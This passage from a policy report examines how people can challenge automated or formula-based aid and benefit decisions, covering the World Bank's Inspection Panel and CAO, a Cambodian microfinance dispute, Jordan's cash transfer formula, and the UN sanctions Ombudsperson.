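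The documented use of automated triage is narrower than these procedures. CareLine sorts emails from refugees in Asia and the Pacific, and UNHCR's planned tool for finding bottlenecks is meant to help managers assign staff to status cases. UNHCR does not describe either as ranking individual asylum claims. If it introduced such a ranking, the existing appeal would catch mistakes only in cases that ended in refusal, and would not help people still waiting.

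### Applying the seven tests

The table compares the cash appeal in Lebanon, when it was open, with UNHCR's appeal on refugee status.

| Test | Cash appeal in Lebanon | Refugee status appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Open to outsiders | Yes, once a year, for refused households | Yes, for refused applicants |
| Independent | No; the agencies set the criteria and quotas | Partly; a different officer, but the same agency |
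| Access to the model and data | The agencies had both, but did not recheck each score | Yes for the file; the decision does not rest on a score |
| Technical skill | Available from the agencies' consultants | Yes for refugee law; untested on software |
| Power to suspend | No; aid stopped during the review | Largely; the applicant normally remains an asylum seeker |
| Power over groups | Only if the agencies chose to change the method | No; each appeal concerns one case |
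| Binding result | Successful families received cash, but no outside body could enforce this | UNHCR applies the decision, but no outside body can enforce it |

Few cash appeals succeeded, but the process helped correct errors that affected whole groups of families. The agencies developed the profiles they used on appeal by studying which families the formula missed. For the 2023 cycle, UNHCR applied these profiles from the start, so families who fitted them no longer had to file a claim and go without cash for about two months. Development Analytics also lowered from 65 to 50 the age at which the formula stops counting someone as able to work, because refugees' health tends to decline early.

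The appeal was still needed after these changes. In the next cycle, after UNHCR had built the profiles into its selection, the appeal led to the re-inclusion of 12,869 families.

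## Inspection panels at development banks

The agencies that heard refugees' appeals in Lebanon also ran the cash programme, so they could change their own decisions. But in the case of the woman in Akkar who kept calling a government hotline, a Lebanese authority decides who gets the money, and the World Bank only finances the scheme. Her main route for complaining about the Bank's part is its Inspection Panel, the oldest accountability mechanism at any development bank.

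The World Bank's board, whose executive directors represent member governments, created the Inspection Panel in 1993. Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026), an article by Dustin Schäfer of the environmental group Urgewald, traces the Panel to campaigns by communities that Bank projects had harmed, notably the movement against dams on India's Narmada river. The Panel's procedure is still better suited to villages threatened by a reservoir than to households that an AI system has scored wrongly.

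The Panel has three members, who each serve a single five-year term. The Bank's president nominates them and the board appoints them. Nobody can join within two years of working for the World Bank Group, and members can never work for it afterwards. These rules make the Panel more independent than an appeal inside WFP or UNHCR, although it must consult the Bank's own lawyers on the Bank's rights and obligations.

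### From complaint to action plan

The woman in Akkar could not file a complaint alone. Under the resolution the World Bank (2025) adopted in March 2025, a complaint must come from at least two people in the borrowing country who share an interest or concern, or from their representative. A foreign representative may act for them only in exceptional cases. An executive director can also request an investigation of a serious violation, and the board can order one at any time.

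If she found another applicant with the same grievance, filing would take fairly little paperwork. According to the Inspection Panel's *How to File a Complaint (Request for Inspection)*, people can write in any language, don't have to name the policy they think the Bank broke, and can ask the Panel to keep their names confidential. But they must first have raised the problem with management, through the project team or the Bank's Grievance Redress Service, so her calls to the Lebanese hotline would not count.

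The deadline for complaints depends on the loan, not on when people discover the harm. For projects that the board approved on or after 8 September 2020, the Panel accepts complaints until 15 months after the loan's closing date. For older projects, people must complain before the loan closes and before the Bank has paid out 95% of it. A family could easily miss the deadline if it learned years later how a formula had scored it.

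The Panel first decides whether to register the complaint. It rejects complaints about procurement, fraud or corruption, and those that concern only the borrower's actions. If it registers the complaint, management has 21 business days to respond. Management can argue that it followed the Bank's policies, admit serious failures and promise to correct them, blame the borrower or other outside factors, or accept part of the blame.

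The Panel then has another 21 business days, during which it may visit the country, to decide whether the complaint is eligible and recommend for or against an investigation. If it recommends an investigation, the board must authorize one without judging the merits. The directors may discuss only a few technical criteria, such as whether there are two complainants and whether they met the deadline. Without this limit, borrowing governments, which are represented on the board, might try to stop an embarrassing case before anyone had looked into it.

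The Dispute Resolution Service, a separate body that also reports to the board, then offers mediation to the complainants and the borrower, and must report their answer within 30 business days of the board's decision. If both sides accept, the Panel waits for up to a year, or 18 months if they extend the talks. If they reach an agreement, the case closes without the Panel deciding whether the Bank broke its policies. If the talks fail, the Panel investigates.

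For someone refused a benefit, mediation may be the most useful stage, because the government takes part and could agree to recheck the application. But it could do so without anyone examining the formula, and other families with the same problem would then gain nothing. The World Bank Group task force's *Draft Report for Public Consultation* (2026), written by outside experts whom the boards had engaged, also criticizes the timing, because complainants cannot choose mediation until the Panel has recommended an investigation. By then, they may expect more from the investigation than from talks.

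During an investigation, Panel members can question any Bank employee who may have information and see all relevant Bank records. They also hire outside experts, who could include a statistician if the case involves a scoring formula. They need the government's consent to inspect anything in the country. The Panel has no fixed time limit but says it generally finishes within six months.

The Panel sends its findings to the board and to management. Management then has six weeks to propose an action plan. It must consult the people affected and get the borrower's agreement to any step that needs the borrower's cooperation. The Panel may tell the board whether management consulted people properly, but the board does not normally ask it to assess the plan itself. The board decides whether to approve the plan.

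Management then reports on its progress every year. The Panel can check for itself whether management has carried out the plan, but only with the board's approval. It usually does so late in the process, and it checks only what the Bank has done.

Without mediation, the fixed periods and a six-month investigation add up to about eleven months, not counting the time the board takes. If the parties negotiate for the full 18 months and fail, the complainants wait nearly two and a half years for an action plan.

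### What the Panel can decide

The Panel carries out compliance review, checking whether the Bank followed its own policies. The Inspection Panel's *Operating Procedures* (2025) rule out investigating the borrower. If a Lebanese official lost the woman's application, the Panel could not hold the official responsible, but it could ask whether the Bank had supervised the project properly, including by following up on the government's promises in the loan agreement.

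The Panel cannot order the Bank or the government to pay anyone. Its report contains only findings on compliance. Unlike the mechanisms at comparable development banks, the Panel does not recommend remedies, so any remedy has to come from management's action plan.

The Panel's rule about harm may be a bigger obstacle for people refused aid. The Panel compares complainants' situation with what it would have been without the project, and "non-accomplishments and unfulfilled expectations" count as harm only if they leave people materially worse off by that comparison. The woman in Akkar had no cash before she applied and still has none, so the Bank could argue that the project had not harmed her, even if the formula misjudged her household.

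The rule makes sense for a road, since a village should not claim damage merely because the road went elsewhere. In a welfare programme, though, the harm is often being left out. A family that lost an older benefit when the government introduced a new formula would have a better case, because it could show that the project had made it poorer.

The Panel's definition of a policy covers the Bank's policies on the design, appraisal and implementation of projects, not only the environmental and social ones, but it excludes guidance notes and good practice notes. If the Bank's advice on testing a proxy means test for errors appeared only in a guidance note, ignoring that advice would not be a violation. These questions arise in practice in Jordan's cash transfer programme, which the Bank also finances.

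When a complaint does get through, the Panel has one advantage over a programme appeal because it examines a project rather than one household's file. A complaint from two people could therefore lead to a correction for a whole group. According to the task force, several Panel cases have led the Bank to improve how it manages environmental and social impacts.

### How many complaints succeed

The Inspection Panel's *Cases Receipt*, an undated running count, records 192 complaints from 58 countries since the mid-1990s. The Panel registered 133 of them and investigated 43, or 22% of the total. Its *Agility and Resilience During Change* reports only eight new complaints in the 2025 financial year, six of which the Panel registered. Management's Grievance Redress Service handles hundreds a year, but its public register lists little more than the project and date of each complaint.

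Bank projects may harm people more often than the low numbers suggest. The task force found that many affected people do not know the Bank is involved, let alone that it has a complaints body, and borrowers are not required to tell them. It also found that the Panel's admission rules are stricter than those at comparable banks. The Panel sees itself as a last resort and fears that looser rules would bring too many cases. The task force disagreed, because the other banks have mostly abandoned the last-resort idea and the Grievance Redress Service would still handle many complaints.

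It is much harder to find out how often complainants obtain a remedy. The Panel's totals do not show what anyone received. After reviewing a sample of cases, the task force concluded that many findings against the Bank had led management to act. But that action can be better staff training, which may help future projects without giving the complainants anything. One complainant told the task force that an action plan had failed to resolve her community's most important concerns, and some civil society groups often made the same criticism.

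Surveys covered 23 mediation cases between 2017 and 2024 at the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO), the World Bank Group's other main complaints body. Complainants from affected communities and the companies involved both rated the process and outcome at roughly 7 to 8 out of 10, while complainants from non-governmental organizations gave somewhat lower scores. These results are encouraging for mediation, but they measure only satisfaction and exclude people whose complaints never reached mediation.

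### One mechanism instead of three

The CAO dates from 1999. It hears complaints about the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the private-sector lender that Indian residents sued in *Jam*, and about the Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency (MIGA), which insures investors against political risk. It has more powers and a larger caseload than the Panel.

| | Inspection Panel | CAO |
|---|---|---|
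| Projects covered | World Bank loans to governments | IFC investments and MIGA guarantees |
| Can open a case itself | No | Yes |
| Needs the board's approval to investigate | Yes | No, though the board can review the decision |
| Mediation | By a separate service, after the board authorizes an investigation | By the same office, without that condition |
| Can recommend remedies | No | Yes |
| Monitors action plans | Only with the board's approval | Yes |
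| Open cases, 2026 financial year | 10 | 46 |
| Budget, 2026 financial year | $5.36 million | $15.15 million |

The CAO's extra powers do not always lead to a remedy, especially once IFC has left a project. IFC sold its last shares in a Philippine bank in 2025, and communities near coal plants the bank had financed were still seeking redress a year later, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Fragile Remedy, Tempered Hope* (2026).

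On 8 June 2026 the boards voted to merge the Panel, the Dispute Resolution Service and the CAO, a decision the World Bank Group (2026) announced the next day. The new body will carry out compliance reviews, mediate disputes and advise the institution on lessons from its cases. A director general with the rank of vice president will lead it and report to the boards, not to management. The CAO's *Announcement of Recruitment Process* (2026) limits the director general to one five-year term, bars later employment in the Group, and sets 3 September as the deadline for applications.

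The World Bank Group expects the merger to make complaints "simpler and clearer" and reduce fragmentation. The merger could help because the Group has combined its environmental and social teams, so the same employees may have to answer to different complaints bodies, depending on which part of the Group funded the project. More projects may also combine public and private finance. When people complained about the Nachtigal dam in Cameroon, three mechanisms from two banking groups had to run the mediation together, each under its own rules.

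The task force nevertheless found no crisis in any of the three bodies. Its draft offered several options, including one that would keep them separate and give complainants a single website. Stephanie Amoako of Accountability Counsel, a group that supports complainants, questioned in the group's *World Bank weighs consolidating its three accountability mechanisms* whether merging the bodies would "actually improve outcomes" if the existing ones mostly work.

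Other critics object to how the boards made the decision. Schäfer points out that the boards published the task force's final report only after the vote, so outside groups could not check what had changed since the draft. Danny Bradlow, a law professor he quotes, worries that the announcement leaves the compliance unit's independence unclear. Accountability Counsel's *60 Civil Society Organizations Call on the World Bank Group* (2026) asks for an open process, with outside participation, for selecting the new head. The CAO's policy already gives civil society representatives a place on its selection committee.

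The most important gap is the policy that will govern the new body. It has to settle most of the differences in the table, including whether investigations need the board's approval and whether the new body can open cases itself. The boards promised "non-regression", meaning that existing protections should not weaken. That promise is easiest to keep if the new policy takes the stronger rule wherever the Panel and the CAO differ, as the task force recommends where good practice is well established. The power to open a case without a complaint would be especially valuable for automated decisions, because people often do not know that a program has scored them.

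The boards also said the old bodies would keep working under their existing policies in the meantime and that the merger would not affect any active case. Two weeks later, IFC's board overruled the CAO in a separate dispute about loans in Cambodia.

### Microfinance in Cambodia

In 2022 two Cambodian organizations, the human rights group LICADHO and Equitable Cambodia, complained to the CAO on behalf of people who had taken out microloans, which are small loans for people whom ordinary banks tend to turn away. IFC had put money into six Cambodian lenders, directly and through investment funds. According to LICADHO's *IFC Board to Review CAO’s Decision to Investigate Cambodian MFI Complaint*, the complaint alleged that the lenders engaged in predatory lending and that IFC had failed to guard against it when it checked them.

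The CAO reviewed the complaint for seven months and decided on 13 June 2023 that it deserved an investigation. IFC's board then reviewed that decision and gave itself until 28 July to uphold or overturn it, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Cambodia* (2023). The Diplomat's *Will the World Bank’s IFC Uphold or Destroy Its Internal Watchdog’s Independence?* (2023) argued that the CAO's policy barred the board from judging the merits at that stage. The investigation went ahead and covered 13 investments.

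The 18 borrowers in the case reported losing land and going short of food. Some families said their children had left school to help repay debts, and Indigenous borrowers documented losses of land and livelihoods. The CAO concluded that IFC had not properly assessed the risks to vulnerable borrowers and had broken its own sustainability policy. Its 142-page report, finished in October 2025, details extensive harm directly related to IFC's non-compliance, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cambodia* (2026). An earlier draft described the lenders' problems in far more detail than the version that reached the board, according to ICIJ (2026), a network of investigative journalists that reviewed the draft.

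IFC's management argued that the sustainability policy covered what borrowers did with their loans, while separate client protection principles covered how people received and repaid them. On this reading, if a farmer borrowed money to raise pigs, the policy would cover manure in the stream but not the loss of her farm if she could not repay. The investigation would therefore fall outside the CAO's remit. The CAO replied that the existing safeguards applied.

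Management's argument has some merit, since a rulebook about environmental and social risk is not an obvious place to regulate debt collection, and IFC had other principles for that. But losing land and going hungry are social harms by any ordinary meaning, and IFC had paid these companies to lend. FinDev Gateway's *Joint Statement Responds to IFC Board Decisions on Cambodia Microfinance* (2026) describes a statement in which a group of microfinance specialists also rejected the idea that risks to borrowers fall outside the policy.

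The board sided with management on 23 June 2026. In the statement IFC (2026) published the next day, the board declared that there had been "no policy noncompliance". It also approved a special action plan "to address the harms faced by the 18 complainants".

That plan could help the borrowers. IFC will hire a local facilitator to help them seek changes to their loans, such as restructured debts, later repayments or adjusted interest. IFC will also help them use Cambodia's own complaint services, including the central bank's hotline and a mediation service. For a family about to lose its land, a manageable repayment schedule may be worth more than a finding against IFC. The CAO will monitor whether IFC keeps these promises. IFC will also offer the same support to 11 other complainants.

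IFC will also support a new financial ombudsman in Cambodia and better certification in responsible lending for about 65,000 credit officers. These measures could help people who never complained and prevent some future harm. But the board's statement mentions no compensation for land that families have already lost, and a facilitator cannot force a lender to change a loan. Amoako and her colleague Megan Pearson wrote in *At the World Bank, “Efficiency” is Code for “Weak Accountability”* (TriplePundit, 2026) that the plan does not fully meet either the CAO's recommendations or the borrowers' demands.

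Janine Ferretti, the CAO's director general, announced her resignation on 25 June. In *Announcement of Resignation of CAO Director General, Janine Ferretti* (2026), she wrote that she had decided to leave "in the wake of the Board's decision" but did not elaborate. Ibrahim Pam, who has chaired the Inspection Panel since 2023, is her acting replacement, as ThisDay's *Mutfwang Congratulates Ibrahim Pam on Appointment as Acting Head* (2026) reported in July.

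The full scope of the board's decision became public on 6 July in a notice from the CAO (2026). The board had ordered the CAO to suspend all its cases about financial consumer protection in microfinance and to accept no new ones until the directors had discussed the policy. The notice lists ten related cases, nine from Cambodia and one from Rwanda. The support that IFC would offer the 11 people would replace an investigation.

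The board also postponed deciding whether the sustainability policy should cover such complaints in future until IFC updates the policy. That is defensible as ordinary lawmaking, since a board may decide that a rule does not cover something now and still consider extending it. Stopping the other investigations is harder to defend, because the CAO could have kept collecting evidence while the directors debated the policy, and the borrowers remained in debt in the meantime.

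More than 100 organizations and experts asked the board to reverse course. They argued, in Both ENDS's *Statement on CAO Cambodia Microfinance* (2026), that a complaints body whose policy the board can set aside case by case "can no longer credibly shield IFC from legal liability". That argument would probably fail in a Washington court, because the judges in *Jam* considered where the harmful conduct took place, not whether the residents had another remedy. It is stronger in European courts that ask whether claimants have reasonable alternative means of protecting their rights. The task force itself observed that accountability mechanisms help support the banks' immunities.

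The dispute shows that compliance review, however skilled the investigation, can address only harms that an institution's policies cover, and that the board makes the final decision on what they cover. The same problem could arise with an automated decision. A bank's management could accept that a formula had wrongly excluded thousands of families but argue that choosing beneficiaries was a matter of programme design, outside the policies cited in the complaint. If the board agreed, even proof of the error would not establish a violation.

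A clearer policy would require the Bank to check the error rates of any scoring system it finances and to make sure that people can challenge their scores. Investigators could then check whether the Bank had met those specific requirements. It would also be harder for the board to decide afterwards that the Bank's policies never covered scoring systems.

The policy for the merged mechanism and the update of IFC's sustainability rules were both still in progress at the start of October 2026, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation. In June, IFC's board announced that the World Bank Group's management would present its approach to protecting microfinance borrowers to the directors over "the coming months". Under the July order, a Cambodian family with the same complaint as the original 18 cannot bring a new case to the CAO until the board has discussed that approach.

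## An inspection panel test case: the cash transfer algorithm in Jordan

No development bank appears to have published a complaint about a scoring formula, a digital identity scheme or a social registry (a database governments use to decide who qualifies for benefits). The nearest is the Cambodian case, in which borrowers complained about loans and debt collection. The World Bank's Grievance Redress Service may have received complaints about scoring, but its public register would not show this. The only guide to how the Inspection Panel would treat such a complaint is therefore the Panel's rules. Jordan is a realistic test case because the Bank has lent nearly $1 billion for a project built around a programme that uses a formula to choose which poor families receive cash.

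### How Jordan chooses households

The Jordanian government launched the programme in 2019 as Takaful (Arabic for, roughly, "solidarity") and now calls it the Unified Cash Transfer programme. The National Aid Fund, the state's social assistance agency, runs it. The World Bank supported the programme from the start and lent much more during the pandemic, when its project also paid for emergency cash and wage subsidies. The Bank's *Jordan Emergency Cash Transfer COVID-19 Response Project* (2022) puts the project's total at $1,014 million, of which $990 million is Bank loans. Almost all of this money goes to recipients rather than to software, but the Bank has also helped the fund improve the formula.

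Much of what outsiders know about that formula comes from Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023). In the first of two selection stages, the fund checks whether the applicant is a Jordanian citizen, whether the household is below the official poverty line and whether its head works for the state or the military. The fund excludes families that have a car less than five years old or a business worth at least 3,000 dinars (about $4,200). Most of the data comes from a national registry that in 2023 drew on the records of 37 government agencies.

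The fund then scores the remaining households on 57 indicators of income and wealth, ranks them and pays the poorest first until the places run out. In the first half of 2022, more than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places. Those that missed out learned by text message or online that they were "not among the poorest".

Applicants also report their own income, and the fund ranks them on whichever figure is higher:

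income used for ranking = max(reported income, formula's estimate)

This catches people whose reported income is higher than their possessions suggest, but it also means that overstating your income can only hurt your application. The application form encourages people to overstate their income anyway, because it rejects expenses that exceed income by more than about 20%. The fund introduced the limit after many applicants reported high expenses and no income. "Ibrahim", a pseudonym for a father of four who had lost his job at a pharmacy, entered an income of 300 dinars that he did not have to get the form to accept his application. If the formula had estimated his income at 150 dinars, the fund would still have ranked him on 300.

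### What Human Rights Watch found

Human Rights Watch conducted 70 interviews between October 2021 and April 2023, 36 of them with people or families who had applied to Takaful. It also analysed loan documents and 395 posts and comments from two Facebook groups, and questioned the Bank and the fund.

Some of the problems they found began with wrong data. A man in Burbaita, a poor village in the south, said the fund had refused him while government records still listed as his a car he had transferred to someone else fifteen days earlier.

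In other cases the data may have been right but misleading. The formula treats high electricity use as a sign of wealth, although poor families often live in badly insulated flats and own old appliances, which use more electricity. Mariam, also from Burbaita, lost her payments in 2022 and thought the family car was the reason. Her family used the car to fetch water when they could afford diesel.

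The clearest problem is that the fund counts only Jordanian members when it calculates household size. Jordanian women usually cannot pass their citizenship to a foreign husband or his children, so the fund treats Hiba, who has a Syrian husband and three children, as living alone. She received two emergency payments in 2020, when the rules were looser, but later rounds excluded her family. She recalled that when she appealed, an employee told her one round of help was enough because her children were not Jordanian.

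Even if the fund selected her, the rule would reduce her payment. In September 2026 the fund's director said that a household receives 40 dinars a month for the first member and 15 for each additional member, up to 100 (Saraya News, *من 40 إلى 136 دينارا .. المعونة الوطنية توضح قيمة الدعم النقدي للأسر*). A family of five would get 100 dinars, but Hiba would get 40.

These interviews show how the system can misjudge a family, but not how often it does, because the interviewees were not a random sample. Most could only guess why the fund had refused them. Mariam may be wrong that the car was the reason, since the fund says that about a quarter of recipients own one. The evidence on household size is much stronger because the fund confirmed the rule.

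The Bank replied that Takaful was among the most redistributive and cost-effective programmes against poverty in Jordan. The undated *Jordan National Aid Fund NAF Cash Transfer Program Fact Sheet* cites a Bank estimate that the programme reduced poverty by 1.4 percentage points in 2021. The World Bank's *Jordan's National Aid Fund Cash Transfer Program* (2024) still calls it a "shining example". These claims may be true, but a programme can reduce poverty nationally and still refuse many poor families by mistake.

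The fund stressed that no indicator excludes a household by itself, apart from the rules on new cars and larger businesses. It would not disclose the full list of indicators or their weights, which it said were "constantly changing". Human Rights Watch showed an official description of the method to two researchers at the Distributed AI Research Institute. Neither could tell what kind of algorithm it was, or whether people had set the weights by hand.

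Human Rights Watch wants Jordan to stop ranking families and pay benefits to everyone in certain groups, such as children and older people. A consultancy estimated that a modest version would cost 280 million dinars in its first year, close to the fund's 2026 budget of 285 million. By 2035, it would cost more than 2% of national income. Whether to make this change is a choice for Jordan's government and parliament, and a complaints body could at most check whether the existing system works as promised.

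### What has changed since

The World Bank has been slow to report how accurate the formula is. In its *Appraisal Environmental and Social Review Summary* (2020), the Bank promised an evaluation that year. Later plans moved the completion date to 2022, and in 2023 the Bank told Human Rights Watch that it expected to disclose the results that July. The National Aid Fund's *Stakeholder Engagement Plan* (2025) describes changes to the formula that resulted from the evaluation, but that description doesn't include an error rate.

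By September 2024 the fund, the Bank, Jordan's statistics department and a poverty expert had reviewed the formula again. They wanted to include groups it had left out, such as small families, older people and people with disabilities. The fund planned to use the new version by 2025. This group correction may have helped more people than individual appeals would have. The plan does not mention back payments for families the old version missed.

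The programme has also grown. The Bank's project aimed to bring it to 190,000 households, and the fund now supports about 250,000 through all its monthly programmes. In April 2026 the fund started a separate programme for families with older, disabled or chronically ill members. The fund's director told a parliamentary committee in November that the formula still has 57 indicators, according to *250 ألف أسرة أردنية تتلقى معونات شهرية من صندوق المعونة الوطنية* (2026), from the Jordanian news site Khaberni. She also said that the waiting list never exceeds 2,000 households and that home visits confirm that about a third of the families visited are in need.

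If her figures are right, few families in Jordan are now refused for lack of money. A reviewer there could therefore correct a mistake without taking cash from another poor family, whereas in Lebanon every successful appeal used up a scarce place. But a short waiting list does not prove that the formula is accurate, since the list probably leaves out families whom the fund has already judged not poor enough.

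### Complaining to the fund and to the Bank

A family denied a cash transfer can object online or by telephone. The fund's eligibility department checks the objection against the application and sends a text message when it closes the case. Staff can also visit the home, correct the record and have the formula rank the household again, which the refugee appeal in Lebanon never offered.

The National Aid Fund received about 100,000 appeals between January and October 2022, which it attributed to stricter eligibility rules. It says it handled around 352,000 cases, including simple queries, from November 2020 to September 2024 and resolved more than 98% of them. This does not mean that the families got their money. "Fatima", the widow of an Egyptian, appealed after repeated refusals. Her case presumably counts as resolved, although the fund upheld its decision without telling her why.

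In one survey, 73% of respondents had never used the complaints system, and most of them did not know that it existed or how to use it. An external evaluation in 2021–22 found that 97% of callers who reached an agent got the support they needed, but this figure excludes callers who never got through. The call centre now has 14 employees for about 2,000 calls a day at peak times, or roughly 140 each.

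Families can also write to the Bank's Grievance Redress Service, which passes complaints to the staff responsible for the project. Those staff can ask the fund to look at a file again, but they cannot overturn its decision. The service does not publish the outcomes of individual cases, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has ever helped a family in Jordan regain its cash transfers. For a determined complainant, its main use may be to satisfy the Panel's requirement to approach management first.

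### Two neighbours write to the Panel

Suppose Salma, a widow in the city of Zarqa, received 100 dinars a month under the fund's older programme for people unable to work. In 2023 the fund moved her into the new programme, and the formula ranked her as too well off. The registry still lists a van she sold after her husband died. She appealed, and the fund closed the case without correcting the record. Her neighbour Nadia is married to a Syrian and has three children. The fund has always refused her regular payments because it counts her as a household of one.

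They write to the Grievance Redress Service, get no useful answer and turn to the Panel. Their first problem is the deadline. The original loan dates from 25 June 2020, eleven weeks too early for the more generous rule that allows complaints until 15 months after a loan closes. They would have to rely on the additional loan of March 2022, which helped to pay for the new programme. The fund expected the project to end in 2025. If the additional loan closed on 31 December that year, they have until the end of March 2027. Management might reply that all the loans belong to one project from 2020, so the complaint is too late.

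The Panel would also reject a complaint about Jordan's actions alone, but the Bank was closely involved. It reviewed the selection method in 2020 and helped revise the formula in 2024. It also attached conditions to the 2022 loan, including a plan for moving families out of the old programme.

The Bank's Environmental and Social Framework contains ten standards for borrowers, and the Bank must check and supervise how borrowers apply them. Standards 1 and 10 matter most here. Standard 1 requires borrowers to assess social risks, including discrimination in access to a project's benefits. Standard 10 requires consultation and a working grievance mechanism.

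In Cambodia, IFC's management argued that the harm fell outside the policy. That argument would be harder to make in Jordan, where the World Bank itself applied Standard 1 to the programme in 2020 and rated the social risk "substantial", partly because vulnerable people might be left out. The project's social assessment then recommended a study of whether the programme excluded Jordanian women with foreign husbands. Nadia could therefore show that the Bank knew about her problem years ago.

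Salma would rely more on Standard 10. The same assessment recommended that the grievance system deal with inaccurate government records, and her appeal failed to correct one. To show that the Bank had supervised the system poorly, she would need evidence that many appeals ended this way, which the Panel could look for in the Bank's monitoring reports.

**Whether the Bank had to test the formula**

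Neither standard expressly requires anyone to measure a scoring model's errors. Management could also point to a simulation from before the emergency project, which found that the formula "approximates well the poverty level of households". But the simulation used household survey data, so it could not test the effect of a registry that still lists a van someone has sold, or of a form that leads people to overstate their income.

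The neighbours can reasonably reply that when a formula decides who is left out, nobody can properly assess the risk of exclusion without measuring how often the formula is wrong. The social assessment reached much the same conclusion, recommending a full technical test of both inclusion and exclusion errors. That recommendation would carry more weight if Jordan's commitments under the loan agreement included it. Even so, the Panel could reasonably find that the Bank had waited too long for the results while the fund kept using the formula, though it would have more difficulty saying what error rate the Bank should have accepted.

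To decide whether a project has harmed people, the Panel compares their situation with what it would have been without the project. Salma has a strong case on this test because she has lost 1,200 dinars a year that the old programme would probably have kept paying. She would still have to connect the loss to something the Bank failed to do. Her best argument is that the Bank tied its loan to the move from the old programme without making sure families could correct their records beforehand.

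Nadia has the stronger evidence of discrimination but the weaker claim of harm. Without the project she would have had no regular payment either, so the Panel might treat her complaint as one about an unfulfilled expectation, even though Standard 1 covers discrimination in access to benefits. She could argue that the project made her worse off, for example if local prices rose or she borrowed money expecting to be paid, but that would be hard to prove.

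The fund refused to give Human Rights Watch the algorithm's weights, but the Panel may be able to see them. Bank staff reviewed the method and helped revise it, so the Bank's files, which the Panel can see, may well contain at least one version of the formula. The Panel's experts could examine it without publishing the weights.

That might not be the version that the fund applied to Salma in 2023. Her file, her score and the scores of similar households are also in Jordan, and the Panel would need the government's consent to inspect them there. If Jordan refused, the Panel could still decide whether the Bank had tested and supervised the system properly, but not whether Salma would have kept her payments if the registry had been correct.

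### The seven tests

| Test | Appeal to the fund | Grievance Redress Service | Inspection Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to outsiders | Yes, for applicants | Yes, for people affected by a Bank project | Yes, for two or more people who meet the deadline |
| Independent | No | No; it belongs to Bank management | Largely |
| Access to the model and data | Yes | Only what the Bank holds or the fund shares | All relevant Bank records; Jordan must agree to the rest |
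| Technical skill | Available from the fund and its advisers | Available from Bank economists | Can hire experts |
| Power to suspend | Not in practice; payments have stopped before families could object | No | No |
| Power over groups | The fund can change the formula, within government policy | Can only raise the problem | Can examine the whole project but cannot order a correction |
| Binding result | The fund carries out its own decisions | No | No |

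If the Panel found in the neighbours' favour, the remedy would depend on the action plan. About 50,000 households moved from the old programme to the new one. The Bank could offer to pay for a check of their vehicle records, and the fund could then rerun the formula for everyone whose record was wrong. Salma might then get her payments back, as might others who had never heard of the Panel. But Jordan would have to agree, and once the Bank has paid out the loan, it can no longer withhold money to encourage Jordan to do so. Nadia would need the government to change whom it counts as a member of her family.

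## Ombudsmen and data commissions that review risk records

The Inspection Panel could have examined all of Jordan's cash programme, but it could not have removed the van from Salma's record. Ombudsmen and data commissions usually start from the individual file. The most powerful ones review records that mark someone as a risk, such as an entry on a sanctions list or an international police notice. Banks, airlines and border guards use software to check names against these records, so one wrong entry can get a person's savings frozen and get them stopped at airports in dozens of countries.

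### What an ombudsman can do

An ombudsman investigates complaints about an organization, tries to mediate, and recommends what the organization should do. Most ombudsmen cannot give orders. They are most effective when a complaint arises from confusion that nobody wants to defend, and least effective when the organization has already made a firm decision.

Many of these offices serve only employees. The UN Ombudsman helps UN staff settle disputes with their managers informally and in confidence, so a refugee with a wrong score cannot use the office. (The Compliance Advisor Ombudsman at the World Bank Group does hear outsiders, but it is an accountability mechanism despite its name.)

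The European Ombudsman handles outsiders' complaints of maladministration by EU bodies. She can demand documents, question officials and open an inquiry without a complaint. She cannot overrule an EU body that rejects her recommendation, but she can report the matter to the European Parliament. Her office handled 3,490 complaints in 2025, up from 2,264 the year before. Agence Europe's *Complaints to European Ombudsman jump by 54% in 2025* (2026) attributes the rise partly to AI tools that suggest the office to people looking for help.

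Only citizens and residents of the European Union have a right to complain to the European Ombudsman. Most foreigners whom EU border systems screen are neither, so she can examine their cases only by opening an inquiry herself.

### Getting off the UN sanctions list

The UN Security Council keeps a list of people and groups that it associates with ISIL or Al-Qaida. All member states must freeze the assets of those listed, bar them from travelling and stop them from obtaining arms. A committee of the Council's 15 members decides who goes on the list, based mostly on information from governments. In the early years, someone who believed the committee had made a mistake had to persuade a government to take up the case.

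In 2009 the Council created an Ombudsperson to receive petitions directly. Malanjum (2025), a former chief justice of Malaysia, signed the office's report for the six months to March 2025. The Ombudsperson normally spends about four months gathering information from governments and UN experts, and about two more putting the allegations to the petitioner and hearing the reply. He then sends the committee a report and recommendation. He considers whether the listing has a credible basis now, so a petitioner who once supported Al-Qaida but has broken with it can succeed.

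If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping the name on the list, it normally stays. If he recommends removal, the sanctions end 60 days after the committee finishes considering his report, unless all 15 members agree to keep the name or a member has the question referred to the Security Council, where the permanent members have vetoes.

Beneyto (2013) explains in *Accountability of international organisations for human rights violations*, a report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, that under the original 2009 mandate the Ombudsperson could not recommend removal, and one committee member could keep a name on the list because the committee worked by consensus. Since a reform in 2011, a name the Ombudsperson recommends removing comes off unless the committee or the Council acts. In the first decade after the reform, the committee never overruled a recommendation or referred one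 to the Council. The Ombudsperson's recommendations are therefore far stronger than those of the Kosovo panel, which the UN mission could block by not acting on them.

By 2024 the committee had decided 102 petitions that had completed the full process, according to the United Nations (2024). It granted 71 and denied 31. One petition can cover several names, so these cases removed 66 people and 28 entities from the list. The 70% success rate is high, but the office took more than a decade to handle about as many cases as a busy benefits tribunal might hear in a week.

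A removal also has to reach everyone who uses the list. When the committee removed an entry on 9 June 2025, Bahamas Customs was among the authorities that announced it, in *Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry* (2025). A bank that had not updated its software could have kept blocking the person's payments.

**Secret evidence**

Governments often base a listing on intelligence they will not show to the person concerned. The Ombudsperson has arrangements with more than a dozen states to see confidential material, but cannot compel any of them to hand it over. Beneyto doubted in 2013 whether the office saw everything relevant. Even when the office does see everything, the petitioner may have to answer an allegation without knowing who made it or on what evidence.

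The *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling requires a firm to show a judge its secret formula, but a government can refuse to show the Ombudsperson its evidence. Refusing carries some risk for the government, because the Ombudsperson cannot give much weight to evidence he has never seen.

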